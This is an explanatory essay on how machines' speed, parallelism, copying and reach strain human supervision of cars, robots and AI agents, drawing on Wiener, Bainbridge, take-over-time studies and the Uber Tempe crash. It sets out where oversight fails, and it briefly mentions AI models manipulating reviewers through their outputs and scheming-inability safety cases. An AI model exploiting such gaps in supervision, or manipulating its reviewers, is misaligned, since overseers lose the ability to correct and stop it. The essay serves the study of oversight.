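# How differences in body, hardware and speed between humans and machines affect the supervision of autonomous systems

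## What must a person be able to do in order to supervise a machine?

Supervising an autonomous system means watching a machine that acts by itself and correcting or stopping it when needed. People do this with cars that steer themselves, weapons, trading programs, factory robots and, more recently, AI agents, which are software systems that use an AI model and tools to carry out many steps towards a goal. Laws often call this "human oversight".

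The person and the machine nearly always differ in *embodiment*, which here means an agent's whole physical and computational make-up: its body, sensors, hardware, speed, location and number of copies. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, uses "embodied" more narrowly, for systems that affect the physical world, and gives coding assistants as an example of non-embodied systems. In the wider sense, a coding assistant also has an embodiment, because it runs on particular machines, at a particular speed and possibly in thousands of copies, all of which matters to whoever supervises it.

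### Criticism that comes too late

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued against an assumption of his day that, because nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put into it, they can step in at any time and change what it does.

Wiener's argument starts from speed. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act far faster and more precisely than people, and this matters even if they are no more intelligent. He grants that people may always be able to work out eventually why a machine did what it did, but they may not manage it until after the machine has finished the job, perhaps years after. A machine can therefore be open to human criticism in theory even though the criticism comes too late to change anything. To control a machine effectively, a person must understand its actions as quickly as it performs them. Wiener's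 example is an ordinary car, which may hit a wall before the driver can react to what the senses report.

A car of 1960 had no intelligence, so the argument can't depend on any particular view of machine minds. Four months later, also in *Science*, the computer scientist Arthur Samuel defended the assumption under attack. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insisted that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by the programmer's rules. His point is about whether machines could have aims of their own, and it doesn't address the problem of timing. Even if he was right, a machine that follows its rules exactly can still finish before anyone has seen what those rules lead to.

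Speed is only part of the problem, because a supervisor also needs feedback from the machine. Wiener writes that human action is feedback action, meaning that people guide what they do by the information they get back. Someone who could change the machine's course, for example with a stop button, may lack the information that would prompt them to do so. Wiener compares this with locomotor ataxia, in which the muscles and motor nerves may be sound but the patient can't feel where their limbs are, and so can't stand up.

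In one of his illustrations, a bottle factory runs on a program that maximises output, and the owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have halted production six months earlier. The owner had plenty of time to react and could presumably have stopped the line on any day in those six months, but he didn't know he needed to.

Wiener's general diagnosis is that two controllers on very different time scales fit together badly, whichever of them is the faster. For the reverse case, where the person is the quick partner, he points to science itself. Fifty years in the development of science are like a day in the life of an individual, so a scientist sees only a small stretch of the process and can only partly judge whether it serves the ends she cares about. (His warning about the purpose that people put into a machine they can't interrupt concerns what they settle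 before the start.)

### Four requirements and one inequality

Wiener's examples suggest four things a supervisor must be able to do, though he didn't list them himself. She must *notice* that something is going wrong, *understand* it well enough to tell a fault from a harmless oddity, *decide* what to do, and *act* in a way that changes the outcome. The factory owner fails at noticing. Wiener also retells the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom won't stop fetching water, and remarks that a boy who had to look up the counter-spell in his master's library might drown before he found it. That boy has noticed the problem and understands it, but he is stuck at deciding what to do.

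Recent papers list similar abilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the sequence as detect, understand, decide and intervene, but adds that the stages can overlap and that a precautionary shutdown can come before anyone understands the cause. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an interdisciplinary framework, sets two conditions: the overseer must understand enough to recognise when to step in, and must have enough causal influence to do so.

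All four steps take time. Their sum, plus any delay in the connection between person and machine, is the *response time*. The *intervention window* is the time between the first sign that an action is going wrong and the moment its harm can no longer be prevented. Wiener wrote no formula for this, and the notation below is new here:

$$T_{\text{response}} = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{delay}}$$

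$$T_{\text{response}} < T_{\text{window}}$$

His example of a driver and a wall can be used to test this. He gives no figures, so the numbers here are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. A car comes round a bend at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and a wall stands 60 metres ahead. The brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, so stopping takes 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres. The driver must therefore start braking within the first 35 metres, which gives a window of 1.75 seconds. The driver takes 0.5 seconds to notice the wall, 0.4 to grasp that the road ends there, 0.2 to decide to brake and 0.4 to get a foot onto the pedal. With no connection delay, the response time is 1.5 seconds, and the car stops 5 metres short of the wall.

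If the car arrives at 30 metres per second instead, the same brakes need 56.25 metres to stop it, which leaves 3.75 metres to spare and a window of an eighth of a second. The driver reacts as quickly as before but hits the wall at nearly 26 metres per second. Raising the speed by half cuts the window to a fourteenth of its length, because a faster car needs more road to stop and covers the remaining road sooner. Above about 31 metres per second, even an instant response would fail. But if the road is straight and a driver with the same reflexes sees the wall from 120 metres at 30 metres per second, the window is a little over two seconds and the car stops in time.

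This inequality is a necessary condition for stopping harm, but a fairly weak one, because a person can respond in time and still do the wrong thing. Both sides also vary in practice, since drivers differ and attention wanders. It is therefore more useful for a designer to estimate how often people respond within the window, and the average response time is a poor guide to that. Sienicki and Sienicki present a similar-looking inequality that compares the interval between consequential changes to deployed AI systems with the time needed to assess those changes and respond adequately. This is Wiener's mismatch of time scales applied to whole institutions.

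### In the loop and on the loop

Whether a supervisor has to keep up with the machine depends on how the work is arranged. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Gipiškis and colleagues define both terms more loosely. Their human in the loop influences most or all of the system's decisions, and their human on the loop supervises a system that usually keeps working without her.

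The stricter wording makes the difference in timing clear. If a system waits for approval before acting, the person can take as long as she likes, provided the delay itself does no harm. An AI agent that asks before deleting a database can probably wait an hour for an answer, but a car that asks whether to brake can't. For a human on the loop, the time to intervene starts running out at the first sign of trouble, whether or not she has noticed it.

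However, a person can approve a machine's output without properly checking it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome, and that without these her approval becomes largely a formality. Reviewers can also show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a critique of one of Google DeepMind's safety arguments, lists this bias among the predictable ways in which human oversight fails, along with alert fatigue, time pressure and manipulation by the model's outputs.

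Automation bias makes it hard to judge supervision by response time. A reviewer who approves everything unread responds quickly because they spend no time understanding what they approve. Prompt approvals are therefore weak evidence of supervision, and under time pressure they may well be a sign that the reviewer isn't checking the machine's work.

### Checking a computer that does the job better

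In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge attributed the problem to the job itself rather than to a lack of conscientiousness in the supervisor. Her paper deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She describes a designer who regards human operators as unreliable, automates whatever he can, and leaves the operator with the tasks he couldn't think how to automate. The operator ends up watching the automatic system and, when it fails, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

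Bainbridge draws on vigilance studies to argue that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the basic monitoring, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed. The classic way to force attention is to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

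Bainbridge's more serious irony is that the company installed the automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to confirm that it is doing the job properly. If people can fully specify the decisions, a computer will make them faster than the operator can, taking more dimensions into account and applying more exact criteria. Bainbridge concludes that the operator cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge at some "meta-level" whether its decisions look acceptable. She calls this "an impossible task" because, if the company chose the computer on the grounds that human judgement wasn't adequate, it is unclear whose decision should stand when the operator and the computer disagree.

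Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching lacks that picture, and if they have to act quickly, they do so on minimal information. Their hand skills have also faded from disuse, so a formerly experienced operator may behave like a beginner and make the process oscillate. Response time therefore depends partly on what the person was doing beforehand, and good automation tends to lengthen it. Automation can also shorten the time available to respond. A controller that keeps compensating for a developing fault hides it, so the trend shows only once it is beyond control. Bainbridge advises that automatic systems should fail obviously.

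### How far the argument reaches

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies. It argues that "if the decisions can be fully specified", a person can't follow the computer's decisions as they happen and confirm each one. Seeing that a decision has turned out badly is often much easier. An operator who could never compute the best heating schedule for a vessel can still read that its pressure is over the limit. Bainbridge suggests displays that show target values, though she doubts that operators will watch them if failures are rare. Where no such gauge exists, the supervisor is left with the task Bainbridge calls impossible. For example, a doctor who relies on software because it finds bleeding in head scans that she would miss can't settle a disagreement with it by looking at the scan again. Supervision therefore depends largely on whether the supervisor can recognize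 a failure without redoing the machine's work.

The speed at which a machine makes decisions is separate from the speed at which those decisions have consequences. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) conflates the two when it concludes, too strongly, that real-time monitoring will be impossible because highly autonomous systems typically operate faster than people react. A controller may settle on a valve position in a millisecond, but if the tank takes twenty minutes to overheat, the operator has about twenty minutes to act, minus the time needed for cooling. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the more careful claim that effective oversight is difficult where agents work at superhuman speed and scale, including where several of them interact.

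A supervisor who is too late to stop one action may still be able to stop the next. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on a particular patient, from systemic oversight, in which developers monitor aggregate results over days or weeks and retrain the system when its performance drifts. Systemic oversight does not help a patient whom the software has already harmed, and it assumes that the institution can survive the harm and learn from it.

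Bainbridge's recommendations vary with the time available. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. Manual shutdown is usable if the process can be left alone for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. With somewhat faster failures, operators may be able to gain time through heavily practised responses, which require frequent training on a realistic simulator. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, as in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, she wants a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they shouldn't build the plant.

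## How do machines differ from people in body, hardware and speed?

Whether a person can respond within the intervention window depends on how fast signals travel in person and machine, how many things each can do at once, and what each can sense and reach. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues, 2021) compares biological and digital systems on several of these points to help people who work with AI form a better mental model of it. Its remarks on what AI can do date from when most systems handled one narrow task, and some are now outdated. The physical differences it lists are mostly still accurate, and nearly all of them affect a supervisor's ability to notice, understand, decide or act.

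### Signals, neurons and processors

Nerves conduct signals at 120 metres per second at most, while signals in a computer travel at nearly the speed of light, about 2.5 million times as fast. The driver in the earlier example needed 1.5 seconds to see a wall and get a foot onto the brake. At top speed, a nerve signal covers the metre and a half from brain to foot in 12.5 milliseconds. If it made that journey at the speed of light, the driver would still need a little under 1.49 seconds to notice the wall, understand the danger, decide to brake and move the leg. Thinking also relies on nerve signals, but this calculation changes only the speed of the journey to the foot.

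Distance slows machines too. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a stop command from a supervisor 10,000 kilometres away takes at least 50 milliseconds to arrive. The picture that prompted the command was also at least 50 milliseconds old when she saw it. Both delays are part of the connection delay in her response time.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also compares components in *Superintelligence* (2014). Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, whereas a processor of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Bostrom uses the term *speed superintelligence* for a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. His simplest example is a simulated human brain running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times normal speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an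 afternoon. A teacup that falls to the floor in half a second would seem to it to take more than eighty minutes to land.

If such a system existed, a person watching it would be too late to intervene in almost anything it did. But Bostrom's argument is about what physics permits, and it assumes a program that already matches the human mind in every respect. The ratio of a processor's clock speed to the brain's is a poor guide to how fast an existing system does a job, because a processor may need a vast number of cycles for something a person does at a glance.

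Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) treats serial and parallel speed as separate advantages that digital minds might have over people. Serial speed is how quickly a system completes steps that depend on one another, and parallel speed is how much it can do at once. Adding processors greatly speeds up a search of a million documents but helps much less with a calculation in which each step needs the result of the last. Higher serial speed shortens a supervisor's intervention window, while higher parallel speed puts more events into the same window, which makes it harder to notice the one that matters.

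### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options, so ten bits can pick out one possibility among 1,024.

Their main example is an advanced typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words per minute, which is 2 words per second. With 5 characters to a word, that makes 10 keystrokes per second. It would be wrong to work out the information per keystroke from the number of keys (30 keys would give nearly 5 bits), because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put the real figure at about 1 bit per character. Therefore:

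$$I = 2\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\,\frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\,\frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\,\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

Typists do rely on this predictability, and their speed drops sharply if they have to type random characters.

People seem to be limited by how fast they perceive, not only by how fast they move their fingers. Zheng and Meister tested this with blindfolded speedcubing, in which the player studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without seeing it. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, and a recent record holder studied his for about 5.5 seconds, which gives a rate of about 11.8 bits per second (65/5.5) for perception alone. This limit matters for supervision because most of a supervisor's work is looking and judging, and a quicker button wouldn't make her much quicker at understanding what is on the screen.

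The figure of ten bits per second is rough. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 28–45 for reading and 30–50 for recognising objects. The typist in the example is also unusually fast. The New York Times (2024) reported that the 168,000 volunteers in the typing study behind the estimate averaged 51 words per minute, which is about 4 bits per second by the same calculation. Estimates for speech depend on the unit counted. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025), a paper comparing animal communication with human speech, cites about 39 bits per second for speech sounds and about 13 for words.

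The estimate also deliberately leaves out some of what the body does. How hard a typist strikes a key makes no difference to the text, so it counts as noise, as does everything the typist's body does to stay upright in the chair. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would push the rate far higher, though he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. He later published a reply with Andrew Pruszynski in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025).

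Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, a paper on brain-computer interfaces, suggests that the two positions can be reconciled if the 10 bits measure how fast a person updates high-level choices. Someone solving a cube decides only a few times per second which face to turn. Practised movements, the spinal cord, touch and the mechanics of the cube handle the details, so a few choices can produce rich, fast behaviour.

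I think this mostly settles the matter as far as supervision goes, except that the report's question isn't about brains in general.

The low figure is about right for a supervisor who reads a log or weighs up a plan, because that work is slow and conscious. Sauerbrei is referring to faster control, such as when a driver corrects a swerve before thinking about it.

The exact number probably matters less than the fact that people can consciously think about only one thing at a time. The light-sensitive cells of one eye can pass on about 1.6 billion bits per second, and the early stages of vision process them in parallel. Later stages discard nearly all of this information. When two tasks both need attention, people have to do them one after the other, and even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that it is "a deep mystery" why people can't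 think a thousand thoughts at once. People also overestimate how much they see. Their vision is poor a few degrees from the centre of gaze, but they can look directly at any detail they want. An operator in a control room may therefore never notice a crucial reading that is in plain view.

People take longer to decide when they have more options. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes a 1952 experiment in which W. E. Hick found that reaction time rises with the logarithm of the number of choices, so each doubling adds roughly the same delay. If this holds in control rooms, a supervisor with only a stop button will decide sooner than one with sixteen possible remedies, though stopping the system may be a worse remedy.

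### Reading what a model writes

Language models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb for English is 0.75 words per token. For the human side, Marc Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), a review of 190 studies, puts the average silent reading rate of adults at 238 words per minute for English non-fiction. In tokens, that is:

$$\frac{238}{60 \times 0.75} \approx 5.3\ \text{tokens per second}$$

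A model that generates 100 tokens per second writes about 19 times as fast as a person reads. In one hour it produces 270,000 words, which would take a person nearly 19 hours to read. Brysbaert found that most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words per minute, so the model writes about 15 to 26 times as fast as they read.

In February 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model on specialised chips, generates more than 1,000 tokens per second. At 1,000 tokens per second, a model produces text about 189 times as fast as a person reads, so an hour of output would take almost five 40-hour weeks to read. For a larger, slower model, at an assumed 50 tokens per second, the ratio is about 9.

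All of these are far below the factor of ten million between the speed of a processor's clock and that of a neuron. A large model must perform billions of arithmetic operations for each token, and it produces tokens in sequence because each depends on those before it. It can read a document much faster than it can write one because it can process input tokens in parallel.

The ratio of 19 still understates the supervisor's difficulty in one respect, because it assumes that she only has to read the output. Checking a claim, or working out whether a piece of code has a security hole, can take many times longer than reading it. The rule of 0.75 words per token also doesn't fit code and tables. On the other hand, much of what a model writes has no effect on anything, and a supervisor who reads only the commands that change files or send messages has far less to do. Fast output strains *review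 capacity*, the number of decisions or actions that a supervisor can examine properly in a given time, and the strain depends on how much of the output she has to examine.

### Where the machine has to wait

Faster computing can shorten a machine's reaction time, but it doesn't shorten the distance the machine travels while braking. Zheng and Meister suggest that once the last human driver retires, engineers can rebuild the roads for machines that process information at kilobits per second. A faster computer could remove most of the driver's 1.5-second reaction time, but the car would still need 25 metres to stop, because that distance depends on the brakes and the road. Similarly, if a robot arm's tool moves at 2 metres per second and its motors can slow it by 10 metres per second every second, the tool travels another 20 centimetres after the controller sends the stop command, whether the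 controller took a microsecond or a millisecond to send it.

Seeing and moving are also hard to compute. Korteling and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that it is comparatively easy to get a computer to perform at an adult level in draughts or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Evolution refined human perception and movement over many millions of years, while abstract thought is recent, so people tend to misjudge which tasks are difficult. Image recognition has improved a lot since Moravec wrote, but supervisors still can't predict how fast a machine will pick up a towel from how fast it does arithmetic.

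Purely digital systems have to wait as well. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning before it answers needs 200 seconds at 100 tokens per second, and in that time a person might have answered an easy question several times over. AI agents also wait for web pages to load, for programs to run and for other people's servers to reply. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a job. If that part takes up a share *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times as fast, then:

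$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose an agent takes ten minutes to do a job, spending four minutes generating text and six waiting for tests and web pages. A model ten times as fast would cut the four minutes to 24 seconds, but the whole job would still take 6 minutes 24 seconds, only about 1.6 times as fast as before. Even if the model generated text instantly, the job would take six minutes.

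A slow job doesn't guarantee the supervisor much time to intervene. An agent might spend forty minutes reading files and then delete a directory in a fraction of a second. The supervisor has those forty minutes to object if the deletion appears in a plan at the start, but almost no time if the first sign of it is the command itself.

### Copies, pauses and updates

A person who learns a skill can't copy it directly to someone else. Korteling and colleagues point out that software and hardware are independent of each other in digital systems, so an operator can copy what one system has learned straight onto similar machines. Sotala counts this among the main advantages of digital minds, since a copy costs little beyond the hardware that runs it. A company with enough chips could go from one AI agent to a thousand within an hour, but training another supervisor who understands the agent takes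 weeks or months.

Copying therefore strains review capacity and spreads defects along with skills. But it also makes the machines easier to understand. Unlike with newly hired people, what a supervisor learns about one copy largely applies to the others, at least while they run the same software in similar circumstances.

Machines can also exchange data directly, whereas people have to put their thoughts into speech and gestures. Korteling and colleagues conclude that two autonomous vehicles approaching a crossroads run little risk of misunderstanding, because they are parts of one system. That may be true of two cars from one manufacturer on one network, but it is doubtful for cars from rival firms with different software. These exchanges can be hard for a supervisor to follow. AI agents built on language models often send each other ordinary text, which she can read if she has time. If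 they exchange long lists of numbers instead, extra time won't help her much, because she can't tell what the numbers mean.

Being able to pause a machine helps its supervisor. An engineer can often freeze a program, save its exact state, inspect it for a week and restart it from the same point, or go back to an earlier version. No one can do this with a human employee. Pausing makes it easier for the supervisor to act and gives them almost unlimited time to understand the program. But events outside the program continue while it is frozen. A drone whose control program stops in mid-air will fall unless something else keeps it flying, and restoring a backup doesn't recall an email the program has already sent. If there are other copies, the engineer also has to find and pause those.

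Updating a system can both help and hinder its supervision. Korteling and colleagues write that AI systems face almost no constraints on updating and scaling. That is a little too strong for cars and medical devices, where a manufacturer may need to test a change or get it approved first. Still, a company can correct a fault in every copy overnight, while retraining a thousand people takes far longer. But a supervisor may have spent months learning when a system tends to go wrong, and an update can make that knowledge obsolete without changing anything she can see.

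Korteling and colleagues note that people lose knowledge and cognitive skills over time, much more than they lose perceptual and motor skills. If so, Bainbridge's operators, whose hand skills faded from disuse, may have lost the ability to diagnose faults even sooner. A computer can keep an exact log for as long as someone pays for the storage, which helps investigators understand a failure afterwards. But a language model works from a limited amount of text and, unless its designers store notes for it, starts each session without any record of the last. Its supervisor may therefore have to repeat the same correction in a later session.

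### Fatigue, senses, strength and reach

Computers don't get tired or bored. A machine that runs day and night is active for 168 hours a week, so watching it constantly takes more than four people working 40 hours each, without allowing for holidays. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching also applies to each of them. Fatigue most directly affects people's ability to notice things. Machines deteriorate in other ways, since batteries run down and dirt covers camera lenses, and these faults may be much harder to spot than a colleague's tiredness.

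Sensors affect both noticing and understanding. A car may measure distances with laser pulses and a factory robot may register forces at its joints, while a software agent receives only text, images and data. The supervisor usually sees this information converted for display on a screen, and she can't notice what the conversion leaves out. People, however, recognise whole objects and patterns quickly, and Korteling and colleagues considered them better than the AI of 2021 at dealing with unexpected situations. Someone glancing at an ordinary camera picture may see at once that something is odd without being able to say why.

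Strength affects the last requirement, the supervisor's ability to act. Nobody can hold back an industrial robot that lifts hundreds of kilograms the way they could grab a colleague's arm, so the supervisor depends on having a switch they can get to that cuts the motors or applies the brakes. A software agent's reach creates a similar dependence. An agent with network access can change records on several continents within a second, and its supervisor can intervene only through the same kinds of connection.

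Computers' heavy use of electricity gives supervisors a way to stop them. According to Korteling and colleagues, a human brain runs on less power than a light bulb, while a supercomputer of comparable performance uses enough electricity for a village. A large AI system therefore depends on particular buildings with a large power supply, which someone can shut off. To do that in time, the supervisor has to know which building the system is running in, and someone there has to be willing to cut the power.

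## What happens when a machine leaves less time than a person needs?

The reaction times in the earlier example of a driver heading for a wall were invented, but researchers have measured real ones for drivers of cars that drive themselves part of the time. They usually measure *take-over time*, which runs from a warning (or the first sign of trouble on the road) to the moment the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. It corresponds to the response time in the inequality, except that it ends with the driver's first action, whether or not that action is effective.

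### Taking back the wheel

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Almost all took place in driving simulators and only five in real cars. The experiments yielded 520 average take-over times, one for each group of drivers under each set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

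The spread of 1.45 seconds describes how much the averages differ between experiments. Individual drivers within an experiment also differ, so the spread doesn't show that five out of six drivers are back in control within about 4.2 seconds. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a lecture on the same data, Martens and Zhang (2020) warned that some participants may have taken much longer than the means, and that collisions come from these outliers.

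The averages also depend heavily on the circumstances. Drivers who held a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer than those who didn't. Drivers who had already done one take-over in the experiment were a second faster the next time. In a handful of studies, drivers took over 1.41 seconds sooner after a sound or vibration than after a message on a screen. Drivers also took longer when they had more time. The average was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency, and the longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Take-over time therefore partly reflects how long people choose to take, and Zhang and colleagues want future research to separate drivers' ability from their motivation.

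For a designer, the slow responses matter most. Suppose that a group of drivers averages 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and that their times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. These values are assumptions, though Zhang and colleagues did find that groups with a longer mean also had a wider spread. The share of drivers who miss a window of *w* seconds is then:

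$$P(T > w) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln w - \mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \mu \approx 0.99,\ \sigma \approx 0.47$$

Here *T* is a driver's response time, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of *T*. If drivers have 4 seconds to take over, about 20 per cent respond too late, even though the average driver has a second to spare. With 7 seconds the share falls to about 2 per cent, and with 10 seconds to about 0.3 per cent. Even at 10 seconds there are about 2,700 failures per million take-overs, so a car that relies on its driver also needs a plan for when the driver doesn't respond in time.

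The international rules for automated lane keeping systems include a plan for when the driver doesn't respond. These systems drive the car on motorway-type roads and let the driver attend to something else. The version of the rules that entered into force in January 2023, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), raised the systems' maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). When the system needs the driver back, it issues a "transition demand", which must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't take over, the car starts to stop by itself with its hazard lights on, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began, though it may start at once if the car or the system has a severe fault. The stopped car is in a *fallback state*, a condition judged safe enough to enter when no human responds.

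At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres during those ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the usual upper limit for this manoeuvre, it takes another nine seconds and 163 metres to stop. The whole sequence takes 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre. This is acceptable only because the system keeps driving in the meantime and must brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. Of the earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues discuss, one described less than 7 seconds as too short for a fully distracted driver and another described 10 seconds as adequate, so the regulation's ten seconds look reasonable. An earlier UNECE text also explains that any on-board screen the driver was using for something else must switch off as soon as the demand begins. This helps the driver notice the demand, but it doesn't switch off a handheld phone.

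### Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel

Many cars on sale assist with steering and speed but rely on the driver to watch the road and step in, even if the car gives no warning. Carmakers often check that the driver is attentive by monitoring the eyes or requiring a hand on the wheel. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether this kind of attention is enough on the AstaZero test track near Gothenburg. The participants, all Volvo employees, supervised a car that followed another car for half an hour. It drove very reliably, although in one experiment it drifted out of its lane after 15 minutes. The car in front then swerved out of the lane to reveal a stationary object, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. In two of the experiments, the participants' car neither braked nor warned them, and 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit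 the object while looking at it.

The researchers had told all 76 drivers beforehand that they had to supervise the car and that it might not react to objects in the lane. Most had received classroom training on this. Reminders during the drive had kept their eyes on the road.

The drivers also had a fair amount of time. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed video recordings of the same 76 drives. The object first came into view about 11 seconds before the car would reach it, disappeared behind the car in front, and came fully into view again with about 3 seconds to go. The typical driver showed surprise more than 7 seconds before reaching it, for instance by stretching their neck to see better, so most of them had noticed something.

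Drivers' responses differed with how much they trusted the car. Those who later reported high trust showed surprise no later than those who reported low trust (a median of 7.6 seconds before the object, against 7.3), but they started to steer 0.8 seconds later, when they had only 1.1 seconds left. Of the 46 drivers with high trust, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 with low trust did. About a third of those who crashed never touched the wheel. Nearly all of them said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. In terms of the four requirements, they noticed the object but did not understand that it was their job to avoid it.

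A rule that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference to crashes. 9 of 30 drivers crashed with the rule, and 12 of 46 crashed without it. Pipkorn and colleagues leave open that such rules could help, since a driver with hands on the wheel might correct a sudden wrong swerve by reflex, or be less likely to pick up a phone. But touching the wheel mainly shortens the last step of the response, moving the hands, and these drivers lost time in earlier steps.

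The experiment has weaknesses. Drivers rated their trust only after the event, so someone who had just hit an inflatable car may have remembered trusting the automation more than they did. There was no traffic, a safety driver sat in the back, and hitting a bag isn't very frightening. But the type of object doesn't seem to explain the crashes, because drivers hit the car and the bag at nearly the same rate (8 of 30 and 13 of 46). *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study of cars that steer themselves under a driver's supervision, also found that drivers began to react to hazards later than when they drove themselves.

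### Five seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h), and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

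| Seconds before impact | The car's driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the system classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar (laser sensor) registers an unknown object, and the system assumes it will stay where it is | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
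| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "other", now partly in the lane, and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
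| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The car's sensors detected the woman 4.4 seconds before the system identified the danger. The delay occurred because each time the software reclassified her, it treated her as a new object and discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't determine that she was steadily crossing the road. The software also had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

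Uber had introduced the one-second pause because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the operator was supposed to recognise the hazard and take over. If she didn't, and the maximum braking the software permitted could no longer prevent the collision, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow down gently, not to brake hard to soften the impact. The design therefore relied on the operator when the time remaining was shorter than almost any take-over time ever measured, and the alert came only a fifth of a second before the crash.

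The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the woman and start to respond. They calculated that someone who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site would have stopped in time.

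The figure of 1.9 seconds seems a little too low. The investigators apparently subtracted the car's entire stopping time from the time to impact, although a braking car covers only half the distance it would have covered at full speed. The car came out of the bend 74 metres from the woman, at 20 metres per second, and needed about 22 metres to stop. The method used for the driver and the wall gives (74 − 22) / 20, or about 2.6 seconds. The average take-over time in highly urgent experiments was 2.25 seconds. An attentive supervisor with average reactions would have stopped the car in time, with a few tenths of a second to spare, but a slower one might not have. Someone already hovering over the brake, as Uber's instructions required, might well be faster than the average participant in a simulator. Still, the NTSB's finding that the supervisor would "likely" have had time seems about as strong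 a conclusion as the numbers support.

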